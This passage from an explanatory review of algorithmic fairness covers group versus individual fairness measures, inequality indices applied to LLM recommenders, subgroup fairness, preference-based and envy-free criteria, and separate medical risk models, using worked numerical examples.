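Many researchers have tried to balance the two kinds of fairness instead of choosing between them. In their 2026 review, Benítez-Peña and colleagues tabulate 16 works on the subject, including those by Dwork, Binns and Long. The most common approach trains a model to make the following total as small as possible:

prediction error + λ₁ × (gap between groups) + λ₂ × (unequal treatment of similar people)

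The weights λ₁ and λ₂ express how much each kind of unfairness matters. For the lender, lost profit can stand in for prediction error. The single cut-off leaves a gap of 0.25 between the groups' approval rates and treats equal scores equally. Either pair of separate cut-offs closes the gap, costs 5 units of profit and treats the groups differently at one of the three scores they share. The lender should therefore switch to separate cut-offs if

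0.25 λ₁ > 5 + λ₂/3

The formula doesn't determine how large the weights should be, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on choosing them or on matching them to legal and social requirements. The formula also gives the same total whether the lender lowers B's cut-off or raises A's. A method that balances group and individual fairness in this way can therefore still level down, unless its designer makes it favour the rule that gives more people loans.

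The evidence for these methods is limited. The three most used datasets, the American income data, the COMPAS records and a set of 1,000 German credit applications, each appear in about half of the 16 works. Only 56 per cent of the works have public code, which makes the others hard to check. Just one work systematically compares fairness, accuracy and the amount of computation required, although several of the methods need a lot of it.

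Benítez-Peña and colleagues also mention more hopeful research, which suggests that some of the apparent trade-offs come from biased data and not from a mathematical conflict. Better data might improve both kinds of fairness at once. But most of the methods require each person's group during training, and many real lenders do not have that information, so they could not apply a cut-off of 55 to group B.

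## Film, job and music recommendations with similar group averages

A recommender system gives every user a list of films, jobs or songs, so its fairness depends on how good each list is. Earlier studies used different measures of fairness for groups and individuals, which made the two hard to compare. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) applied the same measures of inequality to both. They found that a system can serve demographic groups about equally well on average and still give individual users lists of very different quality.

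### Ten recommendations for each user

The researchers used three public datasets of film ratings, job applications and the artists people listened to. They tested four small language models from 2024 (GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) as recommenders. For each user, a model received up to ten items from the person's history and up to ten later ones as examples of good recommendations, then had to name ten more. They gave each model two prompts, one with only this history and one that added three personal attributes: gender, age and occupation for films; degree, field of study and years of experience for jobs; and gender, age and country for music. Adding these attributes usually made little difference.

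The researchers had held back the latest part of each person's record, and a recommendation counted as a hit if it matched an item there. They scored each list with NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a standard measure of ranking accuracy that gives more credit to hits nearer the top. In its usual form, a hit in place i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, so first place earns 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. The NDCG is the list's total divided by the most that any list could have earned for that user, and it is 0 for a list with no hits. If the held-back record contains three films and the model ranks one of them first and another third, the list earns 1.5 points out of a possible 2.13, for an NDCG of 0.70.

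To measure how unequal these scores were, the researchers used several indices from economics and statistics. The best known is the *Gini index*. For n people with scores x₁ to xₙ and an average of x̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. To compare groups, the researchers put the group averages into the formula instead of individual scores. In the example from the first section, group A gave ratings of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and group B gave 9, 9, 9, 2 and 1. The index for these ratings is 0.23 among the ten individuals and 0 between the two groups.

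### Splitting inequality into two parts

Some measures of inequality are *decomposable*, which means that they split exactly into between-group and within-group inequality. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average. Variance is the simplest example. If group g has n_g members, an average of x̄_g and a variance of V_g, then

total variance = Σ (n_g/n)(x̄_g − x̄)² + Σ (n_g/n)V_g

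The first sum is the between-group part and the second is the within-group part. For the ten ratings, the first sum is 0 because both groups average 6. Group A has no variance and group B has a variance of 13.6. Since B contains half the people, the total variance is 6.8, all of it within groups.

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* that the Gini index does not split this way. They recommend generalized entropy, a family of decomposable measures. The version they use is the variance divided by twice the squared average, which gives 6.8/72, or 0.094, for the ten ratings. Because of the division by the squared average, multiplying every score by the same positive number would not change the result.

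Speicher and colleagues proved that minimizing only the between-group part of inequality can increase inequality overall. Suppose groups A and B have five people each, and everyone in A scores 6 while everyone in B scores 5. The variance is 0.25, all of it between groups. If one person in B gets 10 instead, B's average rises to 6 and the gap closes, but the variance rises to 2. In tests on the American income data and the COMPAS records, Speicher and colleagues found that methods for removing group gaps could raise within-group inequality in this way.

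### What the groups concealed

GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model on the film and music data. The table gives its results when given only each user's history. The groups combine all three attributes, so one film group is working women aged 25 to 49.

| | Films | Jobs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 620 | 523 | 16,611 |
| Groups | 12 | 36 | 29 |
| Users with at least one hit | 37.7% | 5.4% | 65.8% |
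| Gini index between groups | 0.130 | 0.828 | 0.162 |
| Gini index among individuals | 0.705 | 0.956 | 0.462 |
| Share of variance between groups | 0.8% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| Share to expect from random groups | 1.8% | 6.7% | 0.2% |

The Gini index among individuals is more than five times the index between groups for films, and almost three times for music. The last two rows follow from the reported F-statistics, which compare the variance between groups with the variance within them. Less than 1 per cent of the variance in film scores lies between the 12 groups, a smaller share than sorting the users into 12 groups at random would typically produce. The music groups seem to differ by more than chance, but the differences account for very little of the total variance.

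The researchers' own decomposable measure, the Atkinson index, leads to the same conclusion. In the version they used, it is

A = 1 − (average of √x)² / (average of x)

The square roots make the index more sensitive to differences among low scores. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, explains that it splits by multiplication:

1 − A_total = (1 − A_between) × (1 − A_within)

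For films, the total is 0.636 and the between-group part is 0.015, so the within-group part must be about 0.63.

The job groups did not have similar averages, but this has little to do with how the model treated them. Only about 28 of the 523 users had a hit, so at least eight of the 36 groups must have averaged zero. Job titles such as "Chicago Concierge Manager" are so specific that a model will rarely name the right one. The job data cannot show much about fairness to groups or individuals.

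### Why finer groups help only partly

Dividing people into smaller groups could reveal some of the differences that the averages hide. Suppose the three satisfied members of group B live in a city and the two dissatisfied ones live in the countryside. Their separate averages are 9 and 1.5, and treating them as two groups raises the between-group part of the variance from 0 to 6.75 out of 6.8. But if the city members had given ratings of 9, 9 and 1 and the rural members 9 and 2, the averages would be 6.3 and 5.5, and the between-group part would be only 0.08.

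Speicher and colleagues proved that adding an attribute can never reduce the between-group part of a decomposable index. When each group contains only one person, the between-group part equals the total. With larger groups, the benefit of adding an attribute depends on whether it tracks who fares badly. Age, gender and occupation will not identify a film viewer whose unusual taste is unrelated to them.

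Rampisela and colleagues grouped users by one, two and three attributes. Inequality between groups rose with each added attribute but stayed below inequality among individuals on every measure and dataset. Inequality within groups remained almost as high as inequality among individuals under every grouping.

The groups also became very small. The film data has 279 working men aged 25 to 49 but only two non-working women aged 50 or over, and each group counts equally in the Gini index between groups. An average over two people depends heavily on luck. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed how such luck exaggerates the differences between groups:

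expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the group averages

Individual film scores have a standard deviation of 0.33. By this formula, the averages of the 12 groups would be expected to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 even if the model served them all equally well. The actual figure was 0.055, so the film results give no evidence that any group was worse off. Leaving out the smallest groups would make the measurements steadier, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalize the people in those groups.

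Checking combinations of attributes can expose serious discrimination that checking each attribute separately misses. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided equally by race and gender, and a model that accepts only Black men and white women. The model accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it satisfies demographic parity for both, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

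Their remedy, *subgroup fairness*, applies a group criterion to a very large collection of subgroups at once. For demographic parity, every subgroup g in the collection must satisfy

(share of the population in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. Because the formula multiplies the gap by the subgroup's size, it ignores very small subgroups. If γ is 0.01, a model may reject every member of any subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of the population. The two non-working women in the film data make up 0.3 per cent.

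Kearns and colleagues require fairness only for subgroups that a reasonably simple rule can define from protected attributes such as race and gender. This limit is reasonable because estimates for tiny groups are unreliable, and no imperfect model could be fair to every possible subgroup, since one of those subgroups consists of exactly the people it gets wrong. But the limit leaves a person unprotected if the model fails them for a reason other than membership in one of the defined subgroups.

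Even this limited collection can be too large to check one subgroup at a time. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is essentially the same problem as predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes. No efficient method is likely to solve that problem in every case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often do well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used them in a game-like training procedure, in which an auditor looks for the worst-treated subgroup and a learner adjusts the model in response. On a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, the procedure roughly equalized false positive rates across a large class of subgroups while keeping the model useful. The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up in which common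 fairness methods often satisfied a criterion for each attribute separately but violated it for combinations of attributes.

### How much of the inequality is luck

The individual figures in *Stairway to Fairness* also need careful interpretation, because the Gini index for film users mostly reflects the share with no hits. Of these users, 37.7 per cent had at least one hit and the other 62.3 per cent scored zero. With that many zeros, the Gini index would be at least 0.623 even if everyone else had the same score. Differences among the users who had a hit raise it by only about 0.08, to 0.705.

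Some of those zeros reflect bad luck. If every user had the same 37.7 per cent chance of a hit, about as many people would score zero as in the real data, and the Gini index among individuals would still be at least about 0.62. Averaging over a large group cancels most of this luck, so we would expect individuals to look more unequal than groups even if the model served everyone equally well. The researchers could separate luck from poor service by scoring several lists for each user and checking whether the same people kept getting zero.

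A good list can also score zero, because a zero means only that none of the ten recommendations matched the held-back record. A user might have loved a recommended film if they had watched it, but it would still count as a miss. NDCG measures how well the model predicted recorded behaviour, which is related to utility but not the same thing. A more direct test is to check for envy, that is, whether users would be better off with somebody else's recommendations.

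Unequal accuracy can also have innocent causes. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, note that some users have short histories and others have such specific tastes that few items suit them. They argue that such users cannot expect the same accuracy as people who watch only popular films. Their measure, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), therefore gives more weight to differences between similar users. Each pair of users u and v contributes

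similarity(u, v) × |score(u) − score(v)|

If one user scores 0.8 and another 0.2, the pair contributes 0.54 when their similarity is 0.9 but only 0.06 when it is 0.1. Weighting by similarity is close to the idea of individual fairness, but someone with very unusual tastes resembles almost nobody, so a terrible list for that person hardly affects the measure. A short history may excuse a poor recommendation, but unusual taste is a weaker excuse, because personal recommendations are partly meant to serve such tastes.

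PUF can also give a good score to a recommender that serves everyone badly. In tests of seven recommenders on four datasets, the least accurate recommender had the best PUF score on three of the datasets. The standard deviation has the same weakness. In the film results from *Stairway to Fairness*, it was lowest for Llama-3.1-8B, the least accurate of the four models. Giving every user a useless list would bring both measures to zero, an extreme form of levelling down. The Gini index is less prone to this problem because it divides by the average score, and by that measure GLM-4-9B was the fairest model on the film data.

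### Whether equality among individuals helps groups

A company that doesn't know its users' race or age cannot measure gaps between groups, but it can still measure inequality among individuals. In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) asked whether measuring individual inequality could substitute for measuring group gaps.

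Closing the gap between group averages is not mathematically guaranteed to reduce inequality among individuals, or vice versa. In one example, six people in two groups share a resource unequally. Swapping the amounts held by two people in different groups closes the gap between the group averages but leaves the Gini index, a measure of inequality, at 0.25. Moving some of the resource from richer to poorer members of the same group lowers the Gini index to 0.21 but leaves the gap unchanged.

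Ghosh and colleagues studied about 175,000 Twitter users whose accounts other researchers had matched to American voter records. These users wrote 269 million tweets in 2021. For each day, Ghosh and colleagues measured how unequally likes and retweets were spread among those who tweeted, and how much the averages differed between groups. The two measures tended to rise and fall together. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures always move in the same direction, reached 0.61 for groups based on one attribute and 0.78 for groups based on two. The correlation was lower when the group measure compared only the best-off and worst-off groups, and it was not significant for political affiliation.

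These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers observed inequality but did not reduce it. A few viral tweets could produce the same pattern by increasing inequality among authors and raising the averages of the groups whose members wrote them. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could show whether making engagement more equal would narrow group gaps. Their data also covers how much attention authors receive, not whether readers get tweets they like, and that attention depends on readers' choices as well as Twitter's algorithm.

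*Stairway to Fairness* gives similarly limited support. On all three datasets, of the eight combinations of model and prompt, the one with the lowest Gini index among individuals also had the lowest between groups. But no individual measure consistently ranked all eight in the same order as a group measure, so Rampisela and colleagues recommend measuring both individual and group fairness.

### When helping unpopular products hurts the least popular

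Recommendations also affect the people who make or sell the products. Many systems favour products that are already popular, so developers sometimes reorder the lists to give less popular ones more exposure. In *Fairness for All*, Pellegrini, Faraco and Deldjoo (2023) divided products into the most popular 20 per cent and the remaining 80 per cent, then examined how reordering affects products within each group. The "individuals" in their study are products, and the harm to people is indirect, through lost sales or attention.

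In one test on beauty products sold by Amazon, reordering cut the measured unfairness between the two groups by about half, from 46.18 to 22.56, and reduced accuracy by 7 per cent. But the average novelty score of the recommended products within the groups, which is higher for rarer products, fell from 0.74 to 0.29. The original lists were worse for unpopular products as a group but better for the rarest ones. Pellegrini and colleagues blame the fixed line dividing popular from unpopular products, because a system can meet its target for the unpopular group by recommending products just below the line, which users are more likely to want, and leaving out the most obscure ones.

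They suggest choosing the products that maximize

Σ (relevance × novelty^γ) − λ × (gap between groups)

where λ sets the importance of the group gap and γ the importance of novelty. The standard method has γ = 0. With γ = 0.1, unfairness between the groups fell to 6.42, the novelty score recovered to 0.42 and accuracy almost returned to its original level. With γ = 1, the novelty score reached 0.88, but accuracy was 42 per cent below the original. The gentle version did not always work so well. With another recommender on the same data, it raised the novelty score only from 0.35 to 0.40 and made accuracy worse than under the standard method.

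Pellegrini and colleagues assume that showing rare products more often is fairer, but some products are rare because few people like them. Recommending these more often may help their makers but give users lists that suit them less well.

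## Recidivism and police-stop classifiers judged by what each group prefers

Demographic parity can leave both groups worse off. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, illustrate this with an invented population of 300 men and 300 women, in which 100 men and 200 women deserve a favourable decision. Identifying the deserving people requires a different measurement for each sex. With a separate rule for each sex, every decision is correct, so 33 per cent of men and 67 per cent of women receive a favourable decision. With a single rule that must favour both sexes at the same rate, the best result is a favourable decision for 22 per cent of each, and accuracy falls to 72 per cent.

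They responded by asking whether each group would prefer its own results to some alternative. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) credits them with the first preference-based fairness criterion in machine learning, an idea they took from the economics of dividing goods.

### Two conditions based on group preference

The *benefit* of group A under a rule θ, written B_A(θ), is the share of A's members who would get the favourable decision if θ decided their cases. Let θ_A be the rule for group A and θ_B the rule for group B. *Preferred treatment* requires that neither group would get more favourable decisions under the other's rule:

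B_A(θ_A) ≥ B_A(θ_B) and B_B(θ_B) ≥ B_B(θ_A)

*Preferred impact* compares each group's benefit with what it would get under a rule π that satisfies demographic parity:

B_A(θ_A) ≥ B_A(π) and B_B(θ_B) ≥ B_B(π)

Each is a group preference guarantee, meaning that a group does at least as well under its own rule as under a stated alternative, judged by the group's total, average or majority. Zafar and colleagues use averages, while some later work on medical models uses majorities.

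A single rule for everyone satisfies preferred treatment, since no group has another rule to switch to. A parity rule also satisfies preferred impact because each group does as well as it would under parity. So in theory, replacing either kind of equality with the corresponding preference condition never forces a decision maker to accept lower accuracy.

When the lender with eight applicants lowers group B's cut-off to 55 and leaves A's at 65, two people in A get loans, but three would under B's cut-off, so preferred treatment fails. It fails for the same reason if the lender raises A's cut-off to 75. When both groups are judged by the same score, the group with the higher cut-off never benefits from it. Preferred treatment therefore allows separate rules mainly when they use different information, as in the example of the men and women. The pension charges in *Manhart* would also have failed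 the condition, because women as a group would have preferred the men's terms.

Whether a lender satisfies preferred impact depends heavily on the choice of parity rule. The lender's single cut-off of 65 fails against a parity rule that lowers B's cut-off, which would give B a second loan, but passes against one that raises A's, which would only take a loan away from A. A lender could therefore meet the condition without changing anything, by comparing itself with a parity rule that reaches parity by making the better-off group worse off.

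### Making the conditions trainable

Group benefit is hard to train on because it is a count. When a model's parameters shift slightly, the count stays the same until someone crosses the line between refusal and approval, and then it jumps. Zafar and colleagues use a smoother substitute. Their basic models give each person x a score θᵀx, a weighted sum of the person's recorded features, and favour everyone with a score above zero. The substitute adds up the positive scores and counts negative ones as zero. For group A, preferred treatment becomes

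Σ max(0, θ_Aᵀx) ≥ Σ max(0, θ_Bᵀx)

where both sums run over the members of A. For preferred impact, the right-hand side uses a parity rule trained beforehand, so it is a fixed number. The training procedure looks for the most accurate rules that satisfy the inequalities. Known heuristics solve such problems efficiently, but they cannot guarantee the best solution.

The substitute can also give a different result from the real count. If A's rule favours two members with scores of 5 each, and B's rule would favour eight with scores of 1 each, the sums are 10 and 8. The inequality holds, yet the group would get four times as many favourable decisions under B's rule. Anyone who trains a model this way still has to check the actual shares.

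### How much accuracy the conditions recovered

The fullest results are in a doctoral thesis by Zafar (2019), *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making*. The first test used 20,000 simulated people in two groups. Each model was trained on 70 per cent of the data and tested on the rest, and the results were averaged over five random splits. The bracketed figures in the table show the share of each group that would get the favourable decision under the other group's rule.

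| Requirement | Accuracy | Group 0 favoured | Group 1 favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 16% (20%) | 85% (77%) |
| Parity | 0.57 | 51% | 49% |
| Preferred treatment | 0.87 | 20% (17%) | 84% (83%) |
| Preferred impact | 0.76 | 58% (21%) | 86% (96%) |
| Both preference conditions | 0.73 | 58% (43%) | 97% (96%) |

Preferred treatment barely reduced accuracy, but it changed very little, and group 1 still received favourable decisions at four times the rate of group 0. Preferred impact recovered 19 of the 30 percentage points of accuracy lost under parity. Both groups did better than under parity, but group 1 would have done better still under group 0's rule. In a second artificial dataset, which needed curved boundaries, accuracy was 0.96 without constraints, 0.61 under parity, 0.93 under preferred treatment and 0.84 under preferred impact.

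On the COMPAS records, the task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and a prediction of no reoffending counted as favourable. Requiring parity brought accuracy close to that of random guessing. Without constraints, Black defendants would have received more favourable predictions under the rule for white defendants. Requiring preferred treatment removed this problem with almost no loss of accuracy, but the resulting classifier failed preferred impact. Requiring preferred impact instead reduced accuracy more, though less than parity did, and the resulting classifier failed preferred treatment. Requiring both conditions lowered accuracy slightly further.

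On the American income data, the model that met both conditions was slightly less accurate than the parity model. The parity model applies one rule to everyone and favours both groups equally, so it also meets both conditions. The most accurate model that meets them must therefore be at least as accurate as the parity model, so the loss must come from the training. Zafar suspects that the loss arises partly because each group's rule is trained on only that group's records.

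The third real dataset covered people whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The favourable decision was a prediction that the person had none, which would mean no stop. Zafar and colleagues gave these figures in a talk, again with the result under the other group's rule in brackets:

| | No constraint | Parity | Both preference conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black pedestrians favoured | 67% (34%) | 50% | 78% (76%) |
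| White pedestrians favoured | 12% (22%) | 52% | 52% (33%) |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The unconstrained model favoured Black pedestrians because police had found weapons on a larger share of the white people they stopped. That pattern could arise if officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence. A model that met both preference conditions recovered about half of the accuracy lost to parity, and neither group did worse than under parity.

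These accuracy figures are a poor guide to real policing. In the original records of 84,868 stops in 2012, 97 per cent of the people had no weapon. The thesis describes cutting the data to 5,832 stops, with equal numbers of people with and without weapons, because a model trained on the full records classified almost everyone as having no weapon. On the full records, a rule that stopped nobody would be 97 per cent accurate, satisfy parity and give both groups the largest possible benefit, but it would find no weapons.

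That happens because group benefit counts a mistaken favourable decision the same as a deserved one. Zafar and colleagues mention an alternative that counts only the people who deserve the favourable decision, as equal opportunity does. They also accept that parity may be the better goal in some settings, such as programmes meant to redress past discrimination.

### An uneven comparison with parity

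The parity models in these experiments were at a disadvantage because they could use group membership only during training, whereas the preference-based models had a separate decision rule for each group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that parity methods with this restriction generally lose more accuracy than they need to. When other features partly reveal group membership, these methods also discriminate among members of the same group.

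*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) shows that even the most accurate parity rule that cannot use group membership may refuse someone whom an unconstrained rule would accept, while accepting a member of the same group whom the unconstrained rule would refuse. This does not happen with the most accurate parity rule that can use group membership, because it preserves the ranking within each group.

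Some of the accuracy gained in the experiments may therefore come from using group membership rather than from replacing parity with preference. Elsewhere in the thesis, Zafar compares several parity methods, and the one that best balances parity and accuracy also uses group membership when deciding. A fairer test would have compared the preference-based models with that kind of parity model.

### Members who would rather switch

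Suppose a group has ten members. Its own rule favours members 1 to 6, and the other group's rule would favour 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8.

| Members | Own rule | Other group's rule | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Favoured | Favoured | None |
| 4, 5, 6 | Favoured | Refused | Worse off |
| 7, 8 | Refused | Favoured | Better off |
| 9, 10 | Refused | Refused | None |

The group prefers its own rule by six favourable decisions to five, so preferred treatment holds on its side, but members 7 and 8 would gain by switching. The three people whom both rules favour cancel out of the comparison:

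B_A(θ_A) − B_A(θ_B) = (3 − 2)/10 = 0.1

With yes-or-no decisions, preferred treatment therefore guarantees only that the members who would gain by switching rules do not outnumber those who would lose. Up to half of the group could want to switch. In a group of ten, if the group's own rule favoured members 1 to 5 and the other rule favoured members 6 to 10, each would favour 50 per cent and the condition would still hold.

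Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that a group may prefer a set of decisions that some of its members do not. The thesis includes an invented case in which 30 per cent of men receive the favourable decision under their own rule and 10 per cent would receive it under the women's rule. Men as a group prefer their own rule, but some of the men refused under it would be accepted under the women's.

Members 7 and 8 may not have a good complaint. If they would default or reoffend, their own group's rule may classify them correctly, and the other group's rule would favour them by mistake. But their group's rule may also predict them badly, as it might for a woman whose record resembles those of most men. All ten members want the same favourable decision, and the rules differ only in who gets it. Despite its name, a preference condition of this kind does not account for people who want a different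 outcome from the rest of their group.

### Requiring every member to prefer the result

Zafar and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which every member of a group must prefer the group's own rule, but they leave the trade-offs of this version to future study. The group's own rule would have to favour everyone in the group whom the other group's rule would favour. In the example, either it would also have to favour members 7 and 8, or the other group's rule would have to refuse anyone with their features.

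This can rule out separate rules altogether. Suppose a man and a woman have identical records, but the men's rule gives that record a favourable decision and the women's rule does not. The woman would gain by switching to the men's rule, and the man would gain by switching if the rules were reversed. The two rules must therefore agree on every record that appears in both groups. If all records do, everyone must be judged by the same rule, and the extra accuracy from separate rules is lost. This problem does not arise in the example of the 300 men and 300 women, because nobody of either sex would gain from the other's rule.

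The strict version of preferred impact is also restrictive, because a decision maker could add favourable decisions to those of the parity rule but never remove one. If the lender starts from the parity rule with B's cut-off at 55, everyone it refuses has a score of 60 or less. Each additional loan would lose money, so the lender could not make more than it does under parity.

An even stronger condition, individual envy-freeness, compares people's actual outcomes. In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah point out that when everyone wants a loan or bail, the condition requires granting every application or refusing every one, unless a lottery gives everyone the same chance.

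### Group envy-freeness

Hossain and colleagues therefore relaxed envy-freeness to apply to groups. Let u(x, o) be person x's utility from outcome o. A system is *group envy-free* for group A towards group B if

average of [u(x, outcome of y) − u(x, outcome of x)] ≤ 0

where the average runs over every pairing of a person x in A with a person y in B. On average, members of A must like their own outcomes at least as much as the outcomes that members of B received.

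Group envy-freeness compares the groups' actual outcomes, so it rules out some unfair decisions that preferred treatment allows. Suppose two groups, A and B, deserve loans equally, but a lender refuses everyone in A and approves everyone in B. B's rule could use other features to refuse members of A too. Group A would gain nothing by switching to B's rule, so preferred treatment would hold, but group envy-freeness would fail because A's members would prefer the loans that B's members received. Group envy-freeness is also easier to audit, since an auditor who knows people's preferences needs only the decisions and not the models.

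But Hossain and colleagues also proved that when everyone values the favourable decision at 1 and the unfavourable one at 0, group envy-freeness in both directions is the same as demographic parity. Applying this criterion to the COMPAS or police-stop data with these values would bring back the requirement that Zafar and colleagues wanted to relax. It offers something new only when there are more than two outcomes or people's preferences differ.

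Even then, it can miss individuals because it averages over them. Let A be the earlier group in which eight people want X and two want Y. Suppose everyone in A receives X and everyone in group B receives Y. A's average utility is 0.8 from its own outcomes and would be 0.2 from B's, so group A has no envy, although two of its members would prefer Y. Unlike members 7 and 8 in the earlier example, these two are divergent individuals.

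Averaging also requires a common scale for utility, an assumption that economists who study fair division usually avoid. Hossain and colleagues scale each person's utilities to add up to 1 across the possible outcomes. They argue that in machine learning utility often has a natural scale, such as the chance of getting the preferred outcome or the financial effect of a decision.

Group envy-freeness also requires information about people's preferences. Hossain and colleagues proved that a system built without that information can guarantee group envy-freeness in both directions only by giving everyone in both groups the same chance of each outcome. Developers therefore cannot simply adjust a finished model's decisions, as they can for equalized odds, without first learning what people want.

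### Individual preferences in later work

In *Envy-Free Classification* (2018), Balcan, Dick and colleagues applied envy-freeness to individuals instead of groups. They called Zafar and colleagues' approach "fundamentally different" and objected that group criteria can be "patently unfair to individuals". They had in mind settings such as advertising, where people want different things and one person can receive an outcome without depriving another. In such settings, a system can remove all envy by giving everyone their favourite outcome, though this may not suit the company that runs it. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) combined individual preferences with the requirement to treat similar people similarly.

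Hossain and colleagues compared the group and individual versions in simulated advertising, with five adverts and four groups of users. In their main tests, training for group envy-freeness cut envy between groups by about half or more, compared with a model that served only the advertiser. In a smaller test, training for individual envy-freeness reduced envy further, between groups and between individuals, and left the advertiser only slightly worse off than group training did. The bigger drawback was that the individual version, which has a condition for every pair of people, took so long to train that the researchers left it out of their larger tests.

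The later paper *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* tries to satisfy group preferences without access to protected attributes such as race or sex, but it still assigns a separate model to each group.

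## Medical risk models built separately for each group

Separate models are easier to defend in medicine than in lending or policing, because nearly every patient wants a correct prediction and the signs of a disease can differ between groups. Many clinical scores already use group attributes. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) mentions a stroke score that counts sex, a COVID-19 mortality score that counts HIV status, and the Denver HIV Risk Score, which asks patients about age, gender, race and sexual practices. As Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues note in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025), heart risk models often predict better when they include sex and race, partly because high blood pressure is more common among African Americans.

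The simplest way to use an attribute is to add a fixed number of points for it to a patient's score. This fails when the same symptom indicates illness in one group and health in another. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an invented example with 604 people in group A and 600 in group B, whose patterns are reversed. A separate model for each group is wrong for 33 per cent of that group. A pooled model, which ignores group membership, fits the slightly larger group A and is wrong for 67 per cent of group B. Requiring equal accuracy would bring the error rate to 50 per cent in both groups, which is no better than chance.

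The drawback is that each separate model is trained on fewer patients. A small group's model may fit chance patterns in its data, and the pooled model may then predict better even for that group.

### Two guarantees for each group

Ustun and colleagues therefore accept separate models only under two conditions. Let R_z(h) be the share of group z for whom model h makes a wrong prediction. Let h_z be the model for group z and h₀ the pooled model. *Rationality* requires each group's own model to be at least as accurate for it as the pooled one:

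R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h₀) for every group z

*Envy-freeness*, here a condition on groups and not on individuals, requires it to be at least as accurate as any other group's model:

R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′) for all groups z and z′

Both are group preference guarantees that count correct decisions, whereas preferred treatment counts favourable ones. Counting correct decisions suits most diagnoses but not all of medicine. Joren and colleagues point out that some people may prefer an inaccurate prediction when a model estimates the risk of organ failure for a transplant.

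The training procedure starts with the pooled model and tries splitting the patients by each attribute, for instance into men and women. It trains a model for each part and keeps the split that seems least likely to break a guarantee. Then it tries further splits, perhaps dividing the men by age and leaving the women together. Each model makes the fewest errors possible for its type on its own training data, so when every group has its own model, both guarantees hold on that data.

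Guarantees are harder to make for new patients. The procedure sets aside a third of the training data and uses it to compare each group's model with the pooled model and with the other groups' models. The comparison, called a McNemar test, uses only the patients on whom two models disagree. The procedure rejects a set of models if a group's own model is wrong on these patients more often than chance would explain. From the remaining sets, it can choose the one with the lowest error rate for the worst-served group, a max-min objective.

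These tests keep a separate model unless there is strong evidence that it is worse. With four groups and three models there are 12 comparisons, and at an overall significance level of 10 per cent, the usual correction for multiple tests leaves each with a threshold of about 0.8 per cent. Suppose a group has 40 patients in the test data, and its own model makes six new errors and corrects none. If the two models were equally accurate, the chance that all six disagreements would go against the group's own model is 1/64, or 1.6 per cent. This is above the threshold, so the procedure would keep a model that is 15 percentage points less accurate for this group.

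Ustun and colleagues tested the procedure on five datasets, two of them medical, and found no statistically significant violation of its guarantees in the final test data. For sleep apnoea, two models served six groups, and the largest gain in accuracy for any group was 30.8 percentage points. For lung cancer, four models served four groups, and the largest gain was 2.8 points. The earlier method of Zafar and colleagues, which uses a separate model for every combination of attributes, violated at least one guarantee on four of the five datasets. The guarantees do not require gaps between groups to shrink. The accuracy gap narrowed by 6.8 points for sleep apnoea but widened by 0.8 points for lung cancer.

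### Three patients gain and two lose

Suppose a group has ten patients. The pooled model is wrong about patients 1, 2 and 3, and the group's own model is wrong about patients 4 and 5. Switching to the group's own model cuts the error rate from 30 to 20 per cent, so rationality holds, but it misdiagnoses patients 4 and 5, whom the pooled model diagnosed correctly.

Ustun and colleagues say their guarantees ensure that a majority of each group would choose its own model. In this example, only three patients in ten are better off with their group's model, two are worse off, and the other five get a correct diagnosis either way. Like preferred treatment, rationality guarantees only that at least as many people gain as lose.

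The claim about a majority makes more sense if patients know only the error rates. All ten would then choose the group's own model, because none of them could tell in advance whether it would be better or worse for them.

That is also the best defence of the switch. Almost any improvement in a diagnostic test creates some new errors, and a rule against harming anybody would block most progress. But the defence is weaker if someone could have predicted the errors. If patients 4 and 5 are the only two in the group with diabetes, a closer look at the data might have shown that the pooled model suits them better.

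An error rate also counts every mistake equally. If the new model avoids the false alarms that the pooled model gave patients 1, 2 and 3 but misses cancers in patients 4 and 5, the group's error rate falls even though its health may not improve.

### When an attribute harms the group that supplied it

Many medical models cover all groups together and use age, sex or race as inputs. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) showed in *When Personalization Harms Performance* that these inputs can make predictions worse for some of the people who provide them, though developers often assume the extra information can only help. Their main example is a model that screens patients for sleep apnoea.

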